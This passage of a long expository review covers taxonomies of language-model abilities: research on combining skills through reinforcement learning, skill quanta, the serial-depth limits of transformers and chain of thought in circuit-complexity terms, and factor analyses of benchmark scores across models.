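So at most about 7 per cent of the combinations could have appeared in the text. On this harder version of the test, which also gave no credit for a skill whose name appeared in the answer, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the text, more than a third of its successes would have been new. For six skills, at most about 0.1 per cent of the combinations could have appeared in the text, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8 per cent. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers could verify only for pairs. They also found that models tended to give higher grades to other models from their own family.

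### Learning to combine skills

A model that has learned two skills separately may still be unable to use them together. Researchers have recently studied this using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Their results appear to conflict at first.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then tested it on functions applied one after another. They report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those, but it still couldn't combine them. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, it could handle new combinations, including chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the text of the same examples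 did not have these effects.

Other work supports the more optimistic half of this result. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70 per cent of those with five, given 32 attempts at each. They also learned a whole family of solution patterns that the researchers had kept out of training. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent in the smallest model and from 58 to 78 per cent in the largest.

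But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), even when a model had all the separate skills, reinforcement learning helped it with chains of three to five problems only if it had previously seen some two-part examples.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model produces, so a model that never produces a complete correct solution gets no useful signal, however well it performs each step. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some could reliably perform every step but failed to improve for this reason. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to get learning started.

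*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single steps with training on whole tasks. A single step might be inserting a number into a list, and a whole task might be making several insertions and deletions in a row. Models trained on single steps often improved little on whole tasks, but models trained on whole tasks generally did well on both. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and merged the results later. All the models performed the individual steps almost perfectly, yet the scores of those trained on single steps soon fell to near zero as the whole task got longer.

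Part of the reason is that errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, will get twenty in a row right only 36 per cent of the time. An early mistake can also leave the model with an intermediate result unlike anything it was trained on.

Most of these experiments used fairly small models and artificial tasks, so they provide little evidence about how much today's largest models can combine. But they do expose a weakness in any profile of separately tested abilities, including the one Hendrycks and colleagues based on CHC. A model could pass every test and still fail a task that needs several of the abilities together.

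### Whether skills are separable

The word "quantum" suggests a part that can be removed without disturbing the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tried this with networks that had learned two unrelated sets of odd-or-even tasks. They removed the neurons (a network's basic computing units) that mattered least for one combined task, hoping to delete the network's ability to do the other. Often a little extra training brought back some of the deleted skill, because the same neurons had served both tasks. The overlap between the two skills varied a great deal with the random numbers from which training started.

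Adding a training penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons made it possible to remove the unwanted skill much more reliably. Two skills can therefore do different things and still share neurons, and how much they share depends partly on how the network is trained. This is consistent with the quantization model, which doesn't require each quantum to have its own neurons, but the sharing makes quanta harder to find. The evidence comes from small networks on invented tasks.

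Separate skills can also merge. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model to simplify strings of symbols by fixed rules, one rule per step. They then set it problems that were too long to solve that way. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none in the two hardest groups. During reinforcement learning, it first got better at single steps, then began to combine several into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an open language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

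### What a broad ability would be

On this account, a CHC broad ability such as quantitative knowledge would be at most a collection of quanta that happen to be used together. These might include continuing a number sequence, knowing that seven eights are 56, recognising that a word problem calls for subtraction, and thousands more. A model that had learned only the common quanta would pass easy questions and fail hard ones, much as if it had a moderate amount of a single ability.

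Quanta could also produce a positive manifold across models. If every network learned the same quanta in the same order, models would differ only in how many they had learned. A model with 10,000 quanta would have all those of a model with 1,000, so it would do at least as well on every test. Factor analysis would then yield a general factor that reflected the number of quanta learned. Unlike in Thomson's model, the correlations would come from the shared order of learning.

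If developers used different mixtures of training text, other factors could appear. Models trained on more program code would learn more of the quanta that code requires, including some that also help with logic puzzles or careful formatting. Those skills would covary across models even if they were unrelated in people. The account therefore gives no reason to expect the CHC groups in models, except where human writing uses the skills in a group together.

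### Objections to skills as a taxonomy

Researchers have no agreed way to count quanta. The algorithm that clustered the gradients sorted tokens into 400 groups because the researchers had chosen that number. If a model learns to compute x⁸ by squaring three times, we could count one skill (squaring), two (squaring and repeating it) or three (with x⁸ as a skill of its own). The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment are similarly hard to count, since each replaces several steps that the model could already do.

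Minniti and colleagues count a function as one unit only if the network acquires it in one coordinated change. This criterion is definite, and it depends on the network's behaviour rather than an observer's sense of what is simple. But a change that looks coordinated in the scores may have built up gradually inside the network, as *Quiet Feature Learning* found. Qu says the central obstacle to measuring skills is finding a valid way to break problems down into them. If a model solves a problem but fails tests of the skills the problem supposedly requires, Qu would first suspect the breakdown or the tests. This is sensible, but it means that the list of skills has to be revised in light of results, much as psychologists have revised theirs.

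The list of quanta also depends on the training data. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, some tasks built on the answers to simpler ones. When the dependent tasks were only slightly more frequent than the simple ones, the network learned the simple ones first. When they were five times as frequent, the network learned most of the dependent tasks first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the simple ones. The network had probably divided the same tasks into different skills, so a list of one model's quanta might not fit a model trained on other data. Large language models learn from much of the same text and so may plausibly share many quanta, but the list would then describe models trained on human writing, not machines in general.

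Finally, people still name most of the skills. Yu and colleagues took theirs from textbooks and used GPT-4, itself trained on human text, to judge whether an answer contained a metaphor or a red herring. The reinforcement learning studies also began with steps that the researchers had defined. Arora and Goyal avoid this problem because their theory needs no list of skills, and they expect models to have discovered many that nobody has named. Gradient clustering doesn't need names in advance either, but somebody has to look at each cluster and decide what its examples have in common. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) observes that the clusters often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

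A real quantum may have no human name. This is less of a problem for a theory of learning than for a taxonomy, because an evaluator has to describe a model's skills in order to report them. So far, the versions of this account that can score a model rely on skills that people chose, and the versions that avoid human lists do not yet yield a usable list.

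## Computational complexity and serial depth as an alternative

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, such as time, memory or successive steps. Because the classes are based on the problems, they do not depend on research on people or on what a particular network learned. Researchers studying language models have concentrated on serial depth, because the design of these models limits how many steps they can do one after another.

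### Parallel and serial work

A hundred people can count the votes in a hundred ballot boxes in about the time it takes one person to count one box, because the work is parallel. A treasure hunt in which each of a hundred clues leads only to the next is serial, so extra people can't speed it up in the same way.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. A player can fill many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

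Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn ones and zeros into an output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when they all do. A longer input needs a larger circuit, and a complexity class limits how fast size and depth can grow with the input length n. In the circuit classes below, size can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

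| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, with gates that check whether all or any of their inputs are 1 | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote, which makes counting possible | Sorting a list, or adding many numbers |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of n, with at most two inputs per gate | Composing a list of permutations |
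| P | Any procedure whose number of steps grows as a polynomial | Working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class includes the ones above it. Logarithmic growth is very slow, since doubling the input adds only a constant amount of depth.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer handles all positions in the text at once, using the results of the layer below. A longer text therefore adds computation within each layer without adding sequential steps.

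In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that anything such a model computes in one pass is in TC0. They see this limit as a consequence of the design that lets developers train huge models on many processors at once, and they expect any architecture that scales as well to have similar limits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC0.

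The proof assumes that the model's precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number, grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the text. That is enough to represent any position in the text or an average over all of it. If precision stays fixed as the text gets longer, the model can't count reliably, and one pass can solve only problems in AC0. These don't include telling whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

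A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The family is uniform if one simple procedure can construct all of its circuits. Without that condition, each circuit could contain hints for its input length that no realistic procedure could find. A transformer uses the same weights for every length, and Merrill and Sabharwal placed it in a uniform version of TC0, in which the construction procedure needs very little memory.

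### Shuffling five objects

Suppose there are five objects in a row, ABCDE, and two allowed shuffles. Shuffle a moves the third object to the front, which turns ABCDE into CABDE. Shuffle b moves the last object to third place, which turns ABCDE into ABECD. The order of the shuffles matters, because a then b gives CAEBD, while b then a gives EABCD.

Suppose the task is to find the row after a, b, a, a, b, b, a, b. The obvious method is to write down the row after each shuffle:

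CABDE, CAEBD, ECABD, AECBD, AEDCB, AEBDC, BAEDC, BACED

This takes eight steps, and each depends on the one before. But two shuffles in succession amount to a single, more complicated shuffle, and one can work out what it does without knowing the current row. Several helpers could therefore combine neighbouring shuffles at the same time:

| Round | Combined shuffles, shown by what each does to ABCDE |
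|---|---|
| 1 | CAEBD, BCADE, ABDEC, CAEBD |
| 2 | AECBD, DACBE |
| 3 | BACED |

Three rounds are enough for eight shuffles and ten for 1,024. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so the problem is in NC1.

A problem in TC0 would need only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list. An example is finding where a clock's minute hand ends up after 1,024 instructions, each moving it forward by some number of minutes. The order of the instructions doesn't matter, so a solver can add up all the minutes and take the remainder after dividing by 60. A circuit of fixed depth can do this addition even when the list is long.

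Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for tracking shuffles of five objects. David Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into this one, so a fixed-depth shortcut for it would mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. A shortcut exists for four objects because their rearrangements can be broken into stages that each cycle through a fixed number of positions, like a dial.

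A transformer that has to name the final row immediately can fit only a limited number of shuffles into its layers. If it may write the row after every shuffle, it makes many more passes, but each can be shallow because it only has to read the latest row and apply one more shuffle.

### How a chain of thought adds depth

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of intermediate tokens it is allowed to generate.

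| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Every task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, including the shuffles |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic chain therefore adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which it would help. To prove what longer chains can do, they showed how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine.

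The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer. Attention, the mechanism by which one position reads from others, divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and gives none to the rest. A position can't attend to itself, and each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input separately. Numerical precision is also allowed to grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the chain of thought. The limits on what a model can compute hold without the special design features, but the proofs that it can compute something rely on them.

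The intermediate steps needn't be readable text. A model can feed a list of internal numbers back into itself, or run the same layers repeatedly, and each repetition adds depth. Filler tokens fixed in advance add no depth, because the model can process them all in the same pass. Diffusion models produce an output by repeatedly removing noise from it, but Liu and colleagues proved that a well-trained one still can't solve problems outside TC0 if its network lies in TC0 and its output has a fixed size.

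More layers can replace some of the writing. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can track a fixed number of states over inputs of any length. They calculated that one pass should be enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers, and about 440,000 with 80 layers, so every four extra layers roughly double the length. Making the network wider is far less efficient, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

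### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and the prediction of physical systems, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They argue that researchers overlook this when they report a model's size or total computation as a single number, and they recommend that benchmarks put serial problems in a separate category.

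They call a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it with depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition, composing shuffles is a parallel problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "maximally serial" because it counts a problem as serial if fixed depth isn't enough to solve it. The papers agree about the mathematics, but anyone labelling benchmark questions "serial" would have to choose between the definitions. Recording how the required depth grows with question length would avoid the choice.

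The hypothesis is strongest for problems proven to be as hard to parallelise as any in P. One is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a rule about their neighbours. Even when the rule has only eight entries, there is no general shortcut to a distant row unless every problem in P has one.

The case that mathematical questions require serial computation is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that solving a school word problem resembles evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, since each intermediate result feeds into later ones. But a fixed-depth network can easily handle a problem with six such steps. The resemblance shows how word problems could become serial as they get longer, but it doesn't show that the problems in a particular benchmark are serial.

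Some evidence comes from comparing serial with parallel computation. On mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of thought did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. When networks were trained to move a simulated humanoid, one with eight layers did better than a much wider one with four. Both results favour serial computation, though a long chain may also help in other ways, such as by giving a model room to correct its mistakes.

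### Experiments that vary depth but not subject

He, Fan and colleagues tested the theory more directly by giving small transformers tasks that looked alike but differed in depth. Each question was a list of up to 128 moves, and the answer was always one of 60 possible results. In the first task, the moves added up like those of a minute hand. The second paired rearrangements of four objects with turns of a five-position dial. The third used rearrangements of five objects, like those described earlier, which can reach 60 of the 120 possible orders.

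The team trained some networks to answer directly and others to write every intermediate result. They then replaced the second group's intermediate results with filler before the answer. Guessing would give an accuracy of .017.

| Task, with 128 moves | Trained to answer directly | Trained with a chain | Same network, chain replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute hand | 1.00 | 1.00 | Chance |
| Four objects and a dial | .25 | 1.00 | Chance |
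| Five objects | Chance | 1.00 | Chance |

The contrast between the minute hand and the five objects is good evidence that depth matters separately from subject matter and answer format. Deeper networks also kept track of the five objects for longer without a chain: about the first 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight, which is close to the length of the longest list in the experiment.

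The middle row shows that depth isn't the whole explanation. A circuit of fixed depth can solve the task with four objects and a dial, but training didn't produce one. The networks learned only the part of the answer that could be found by counting, which narrowed 60 possibilities to four.

In the last column, networks trained with a chain of thought fell to chance without it, even on the minute-hand task, which other networks solved in one pass. So when a model fails in the common experiment of removing its chain of thought, the task may still not require one.

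This affects how the team's results on real benchmarks can be interpreted. When they replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 0.52 to 0.60. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82. The models clearly relied on their chains, but nobody knows how well a model trained to answer these problems directly could do. Shuffling the sentences of a chain hardly changed accuracy, while shuffling its tokens was about as harmful as deleting it. Apparently some sentence in the finished chain stated the answer, and the model only had to find it.

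The team also gave Qwen3 models of various sizes the five-object task in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62 per cent of four-move problems and 29 per cent of eight-move problems right. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any length from 4 to 16 moves, and the models did equally badly on the two tasks for which fixed depth is enough.

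Depth can't explain that failure, because by Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation a 32-layer transformer could track far more than four moves. The models had presumably never learned to do the task in one pass. Complexity class therefore predicted little about how large models performed on short problems without a chain of thought.

### How depth cuts across human categories

A reasoning test might show rows of black and white squares, each produced from the row above by the same unstated rule. In one question, the test-taker has to find the next row, and in another, the row fifty steps after the last one shown. A psychologist would probably count both as fluid reasoning, because both require discovering a rule and applying it. But a solver that knows the rule can fill in every square of the next row at the same time, while it may need fifty successive steps to reach the later row.

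A memory question and a reasoning question may also have the same depth. A memory test might say, in scrambled order, that Anna gave a key to Ben, Ben gave it to Carla, and so on through eight people, then ask who ended up with the key. A reasoning test might give the rules "if Anna goes, Ben goes", "if Ben goes, Carla goes", and so on through eight people, also in scrambled order, then ask whether the eighth person goes if Anna does. In both cases, the solver has to follow seven links.

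The working memory task in *A Definition of AGI* is to add a number to a short list and then reverse the list. This task, by contrast, is shallow for a model that can still read the list, because each item of the answer depends on a single position in the input. A model could therefore pass this test but lose track of the key. An evaluator who classified both tasks as tests of working memory might think the model's memory is unreliable, even though the tasks differ mainly in serial depth.

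None of ADeLe's 18 scales measures serial depth. The closest is volume, which is based on human working time. But a person might spend an hour on sixty easy sums or on a single proof, and only the proof may need a long chain of dependent steps. Rating depth separately would distinguish these tasks while keeping the human categories.

### What depth leaves out

Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit, but every test has a longest question. A large enough circuit could store all the answers for any one length, so no individual question is in NC1 and outside TC0. An evaluator would need an estimate of how many successive steps a question of a given length requires, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's figures for 32 and 80 layers.

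Complexity classes also usually describe the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice, or give a good enough answer. He, Fan and colleagues avoid this problem for the five-object task by proving that no fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists, assuming a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. No such result exists for the problems in MATH-500.

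A transformer that could solve a problem with the right weights may never learn them, as in the task with four objects and a dial. In another of the team's experiments, networks that wrote down only every k-th intermediate result all stayed at chance, and only those that wrote down every result did better. Insufficient depth can't explain the failures at small k, because four-layer networks had tracked about 30 moves in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found a closer match between theory and training, since the depth that networks needed to learn difficult state-tracking tasks grew with log n, as predicted.

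Serial depth also depends partly on what counts as a basic step. For example, telling whether a long string has an odd or even number of ones is very hard for fixed-depth circuits without majority gates, but easy for those with them. So serial depth still depends on the solver, though less than human difficulty does.

The biggest gap in a taxonomy based on serial depth is knowledge. Recalling the capital of France takes about as many steps as recalling the terms of an obscure treaty, yet a model may know only one of them. Depth also can't distinguish law from chemistry. It describes only one kind of task demand, so a profile of a model would need to include others.

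### Results that depend on unproved conjectures

Some of the results above are theorems. Others assume that two complexity classes differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| One pass with logarithmic precision stays inside TC0 | None |
| One pass with fixed precision can't tell odd from even in long strings | None |
| A chain of polynomial length gives exactly the problems in P, in the idealised transformer | None |
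| One pass can't compose arbitrarily long lists of shuffles of five objects | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| A logarithmic chain can't solve every problem in P | Some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory |
| Some problems in P are inherently serial in Liu and colleagues' sense | Circuits of low depth can't solve everything in P |

The only unproved assumption in *Ceiling of a Task* is that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, a circuit of fixed depth could compose any list of shuffles, even of five objects. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues showed that, with fixed precision, a chain of thought lets a transformer of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers. Under fixed precision, the odd-or-even task can replace the shuffles, and its hardness is proved. But that model of a transformer can't count, so it is a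 less realistic description of large models.

He, Fan and colleagues listed TC0 versus NC1 as an open problem in September 2026, and it remains open. The field's most important result since then, a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP differ, which Anthropic published in November, doesn't settle it. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, in which circuits may only add and multiply. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, he writes that there are no good approaches to P versus NP.

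### What the 2026 refutations changed

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values to n variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. The strong version held that, as the conditions are allowed to get longer, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to that of trying all 2^n combinations. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refuted both, because its exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

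Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. Fortnow gives three examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) of lower bounds that have lost their support:

- Finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network of n people takes time exponential in n.
- Finding such a group of k people takes a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group is close to the best possible method.
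- Finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n takes about n² steps, if the vectors have somewhat more than log n coordinates.

These bounds may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need another justification. The new algorithm also does not help with some well-known hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

In the same month, Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two other hypotheses about running time in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. She solved 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, in about n^1.9992 steps, where many had thought n² essentially necessary. She also found the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points in about n^2.9995 steps, where the standard method takes n³.

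None of the transformer results in the table above assumed any of these hypotheses, so the refutations leave the classification by serial depth intact. A finer classification that ranked tasks by their exact running time would have lost much of its basis. The refutations are also a reason for some caution about TC0 and NC1, because the belief that the two classes differ also rests partly on nobody having found a better method.

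Even a proof that TC0 equals NC1 might matter little in practice, because the fixed-depth circuit for composing shuffles could be far too large for any transformer to contain. The new 3-SAT algorithm has a similar limitation. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

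## Ability dimensions computed from differences between models

Researchers can also derive a taxonomy for machines the way they derived the human one, by applying factor analysis to models' scores instead of people's. This avoids assuming that vocabulary and general knowledge belong together in a model because they do in people. The resulting dimensions can cover knowledge, which serial depth leaves out, and are few enough to list, unlike skill quanta.

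### From a table of scores to named skills

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied the whole procedure to 60 language models and 44 benchmarks, which ranged from answering medical questions to summarising news stories. They arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They averaged each score over three wordings of the instructions, which should reduce the systematic errors that Jo and Wilson warned about. They then standardised the scores, as is usual when computing correlations.

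The next step is extraction. The program looks for loadings that reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between benchmarks i and j should be about

r_ij = λ_i1 λ_j1 + λ_i2 λ_j2 + … + λ_iC λ_jC

Here λ_i1 is benchmark i's loading on the first factor, and C is the number of factors, which the researchers have to choose. The program adjusts the loadings until the remaining differences are as small as possible.

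Many sets of loadings fit equally well, as Thurstone's comparison with forces implies, so researchers rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret. They usually look for a version in which each test has a high loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the rest. Rotation can change the resulting dimensions a good deal. For example, the imaginary table of vocabulary, general knowledge, matrices and number series can be described with principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores. Each component is chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible, including variation that belongs to a single test. The first weights all four tests equally and has an eigenvalue of 2.2, so it captures as much variation as 2.2 tests, or 55 per cent of the total. The second contrasts the verbal tests with the reasoning tests and has an eigenvalue of 1.0. Rotating the pair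 by 45 degrees keeps the same information but replaces the dominant general dimension and the smaller contrast with a verbal dimension and a reasoning dimension that capture 1.6 each.

Finally, someone has to name the factors. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose names after reading summaries of the benchmarks with the highest loadings:

| Factor | A task that belongs to it |
|---|---|
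| General language understanding | Tell whether two sentences mean the same |
| Fine-grained entailment and token bias | Tell whether a sentence answers a question |
| Document reading, retrieval and summarisation | Answer questions about a passage |
| Truthful instruction generation | Answer without making things up |
| Specialised domain knowledge | Answer medical questions |
| Social and ethical judgement | Recognise toxic comments |
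| Faithful summarisation and quantitative precision | Summarise a story accurately |
| Graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning | Answer hard science questions |

Some of the factor names fit better than others, and a reader who saw only the names would probably expect a much tidier list than the loadings support. MMLU, which includes many law questions, had its highest loading (.64) on "entailment and token bias". Mathematics problems loaded on the same factor as faithful summaries, perhaps because both require exactness. No benchmark loaded above .38 on social and ethical judgement, so that factor accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variation in any of them.

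### Why the number of dimensions varies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues made the first such attempt in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation, and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. After rotation, these accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation in scores and correlated with one another at .22 to .51. With so few models, the fit was predictably poor, at .70 on an index where researchers usually want at least .90.

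Their reasoning factor is also hard to interpret. Its highest loadings came from a test of social bias and a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, ahead of the mathematics tests. Burnell and colleagues suggest that on these two tests a model has to reason in the moment to avoid a tempting stored answer. But models trained to follow instructions also tended to score higher on this factor (a correlation of .44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−.50). The two factors may partly reflect whether a model had this training.

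*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes another early study, in which Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components. The first component captured about 80 per cent of the variation, and the three together captured 96.7 per cent. They wanted the components mainly for forecasting, and used those of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks. These predictions were better than those based on model size or training computation.

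Later studies cover more models but still disagree on the number of dimensions. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

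| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for the number of dimensions | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Best predictions | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85 per cent of variation | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

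The models and tests differ, but so do the rules, and the rules can disagree even about a single table. The four imaginary tests have eigenvalues of 2.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose the scores come from a few hundred people:

| Rule | What it keeps | Dimensions in the four-test table |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Every component with an eigenvalue above 1 | 1, with the second exactly on the line |
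| Parallel analysis | Components with larger eigenvalues than random scores would give | 1 |
| Variation threshold | Enough components to capture 85 per cent of the variation | 3 |
| Fit | The fewest factors that reproduce the correlations well | 2 |

The correct number of factors here is two, since one factor can't reproduce the table. The stricter rules leave out the second factor, and the variation threshold adds a meaningless third.

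Kaiser's rule keeps far too many factors when there are almost as many tests as models. Chance produces some correlations even between unrelated scores, and the largest eigenvalue is then roughly (1 + √(tests/models))². With 44 tests and 60 models, that is about 3.4, so even random scores would easily have exceeded the rule's threshold of 1. Parallel analysis might well have kept fewer than eight factors in Maimon and colleagues' data.

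Maimon and colleagues also checked their choice of eight factors by trying other numbers. With six or seven, some of the original skills merged or disappeared, while with nine or ten, the eight stayed roughly in place and the added factors were redundant. This is a reason to prefer eight for this table, though the researchers explicitly don't claim it is the only correct number.

### Size and release date as common causes

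In a group of children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and arithmetic scores correlate because older children have bigger feet and know more arithmetic. Model size and release date could have the same effect on test scores. Larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on different skills would correlate even if the skills had nothing else in common.

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between tasks is explained by model size. He took the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was .64. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to .48.

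This is about what one would expect if size accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in every task. Two such tasks would correlate at .30 through size alone, and removing size would reduce a correlation of .64 to

(.64 − .30) / (1 − .30) = .49

In the actual data, model size accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the correlation. Size is clearly an important common cause, and shared ancestry among the models may explain part of the rest.

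Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis mistakes size for an ability. He proposes a "structured capabilities model", which includes size as an influence on the abilities. A model's level of ability k is

ability_k = w_k × log(size) + remainder_k

The weight w_k says how strongly the ability depends on size, and the remainder allows two models of equal size to differ. Scores then depend on the abilities as in ordinary factor analysis:

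adjusted score on task i = L_i1 × ability₁ + … + L_i5 × ability₅ + error_i

L_i1 is the task's loading on the first ability. The error term captures variation specific to the task, such as the effect of awkward wording. Principal component analysis would mix this variation in with the abilities.

The scores need adjusting because they can't rise above 1 or, on average, fall much below the guessing rate c. Kearns therefore replaces each score s, up to a choice of zero and unit, with

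log[(s − c) / (1 − s)]

On a task with four options, c is .25, so scores of .40, .70 and .95 become −1.39, 0.41 and 2.64. The second gain is now larger than the first, although it was smaller in the raw scores. This makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest.

Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores gave one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation and was related to model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. The first covered simple tasks such as counting, and scores on it began to rise in fairly small models. The second covered logical deduction and sarcasm. The third covered tasks such as tracking shuffled objects, which mostly the largest models could do.

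Kearns takes this as evidence that size produced the illusion of a dominant factor. But when he adjusted the scores and left size out, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the adjustment split the factor. Two statistics that penalise needless complexity were better with size included, while other measures of fit were slightly better without it.

He also tested how well each method predicted task scores. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated the abilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the task's scores on the lower-scoring 80 per cent of models, and predicted the scores of the rest. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 tasks and had a lower mean squared error (1.16 against 1.47), but chance could easily produce a difference this large. Predictions from model size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.56, so the abilities contain information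 that size doesn't. The structured model is a sensible way to include a known cause, but there is only weak evidence that it finds better abilities.

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers who study those models use release date instead. Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent and all the correlations stayed positive, so the general dimension again remained after the correction.

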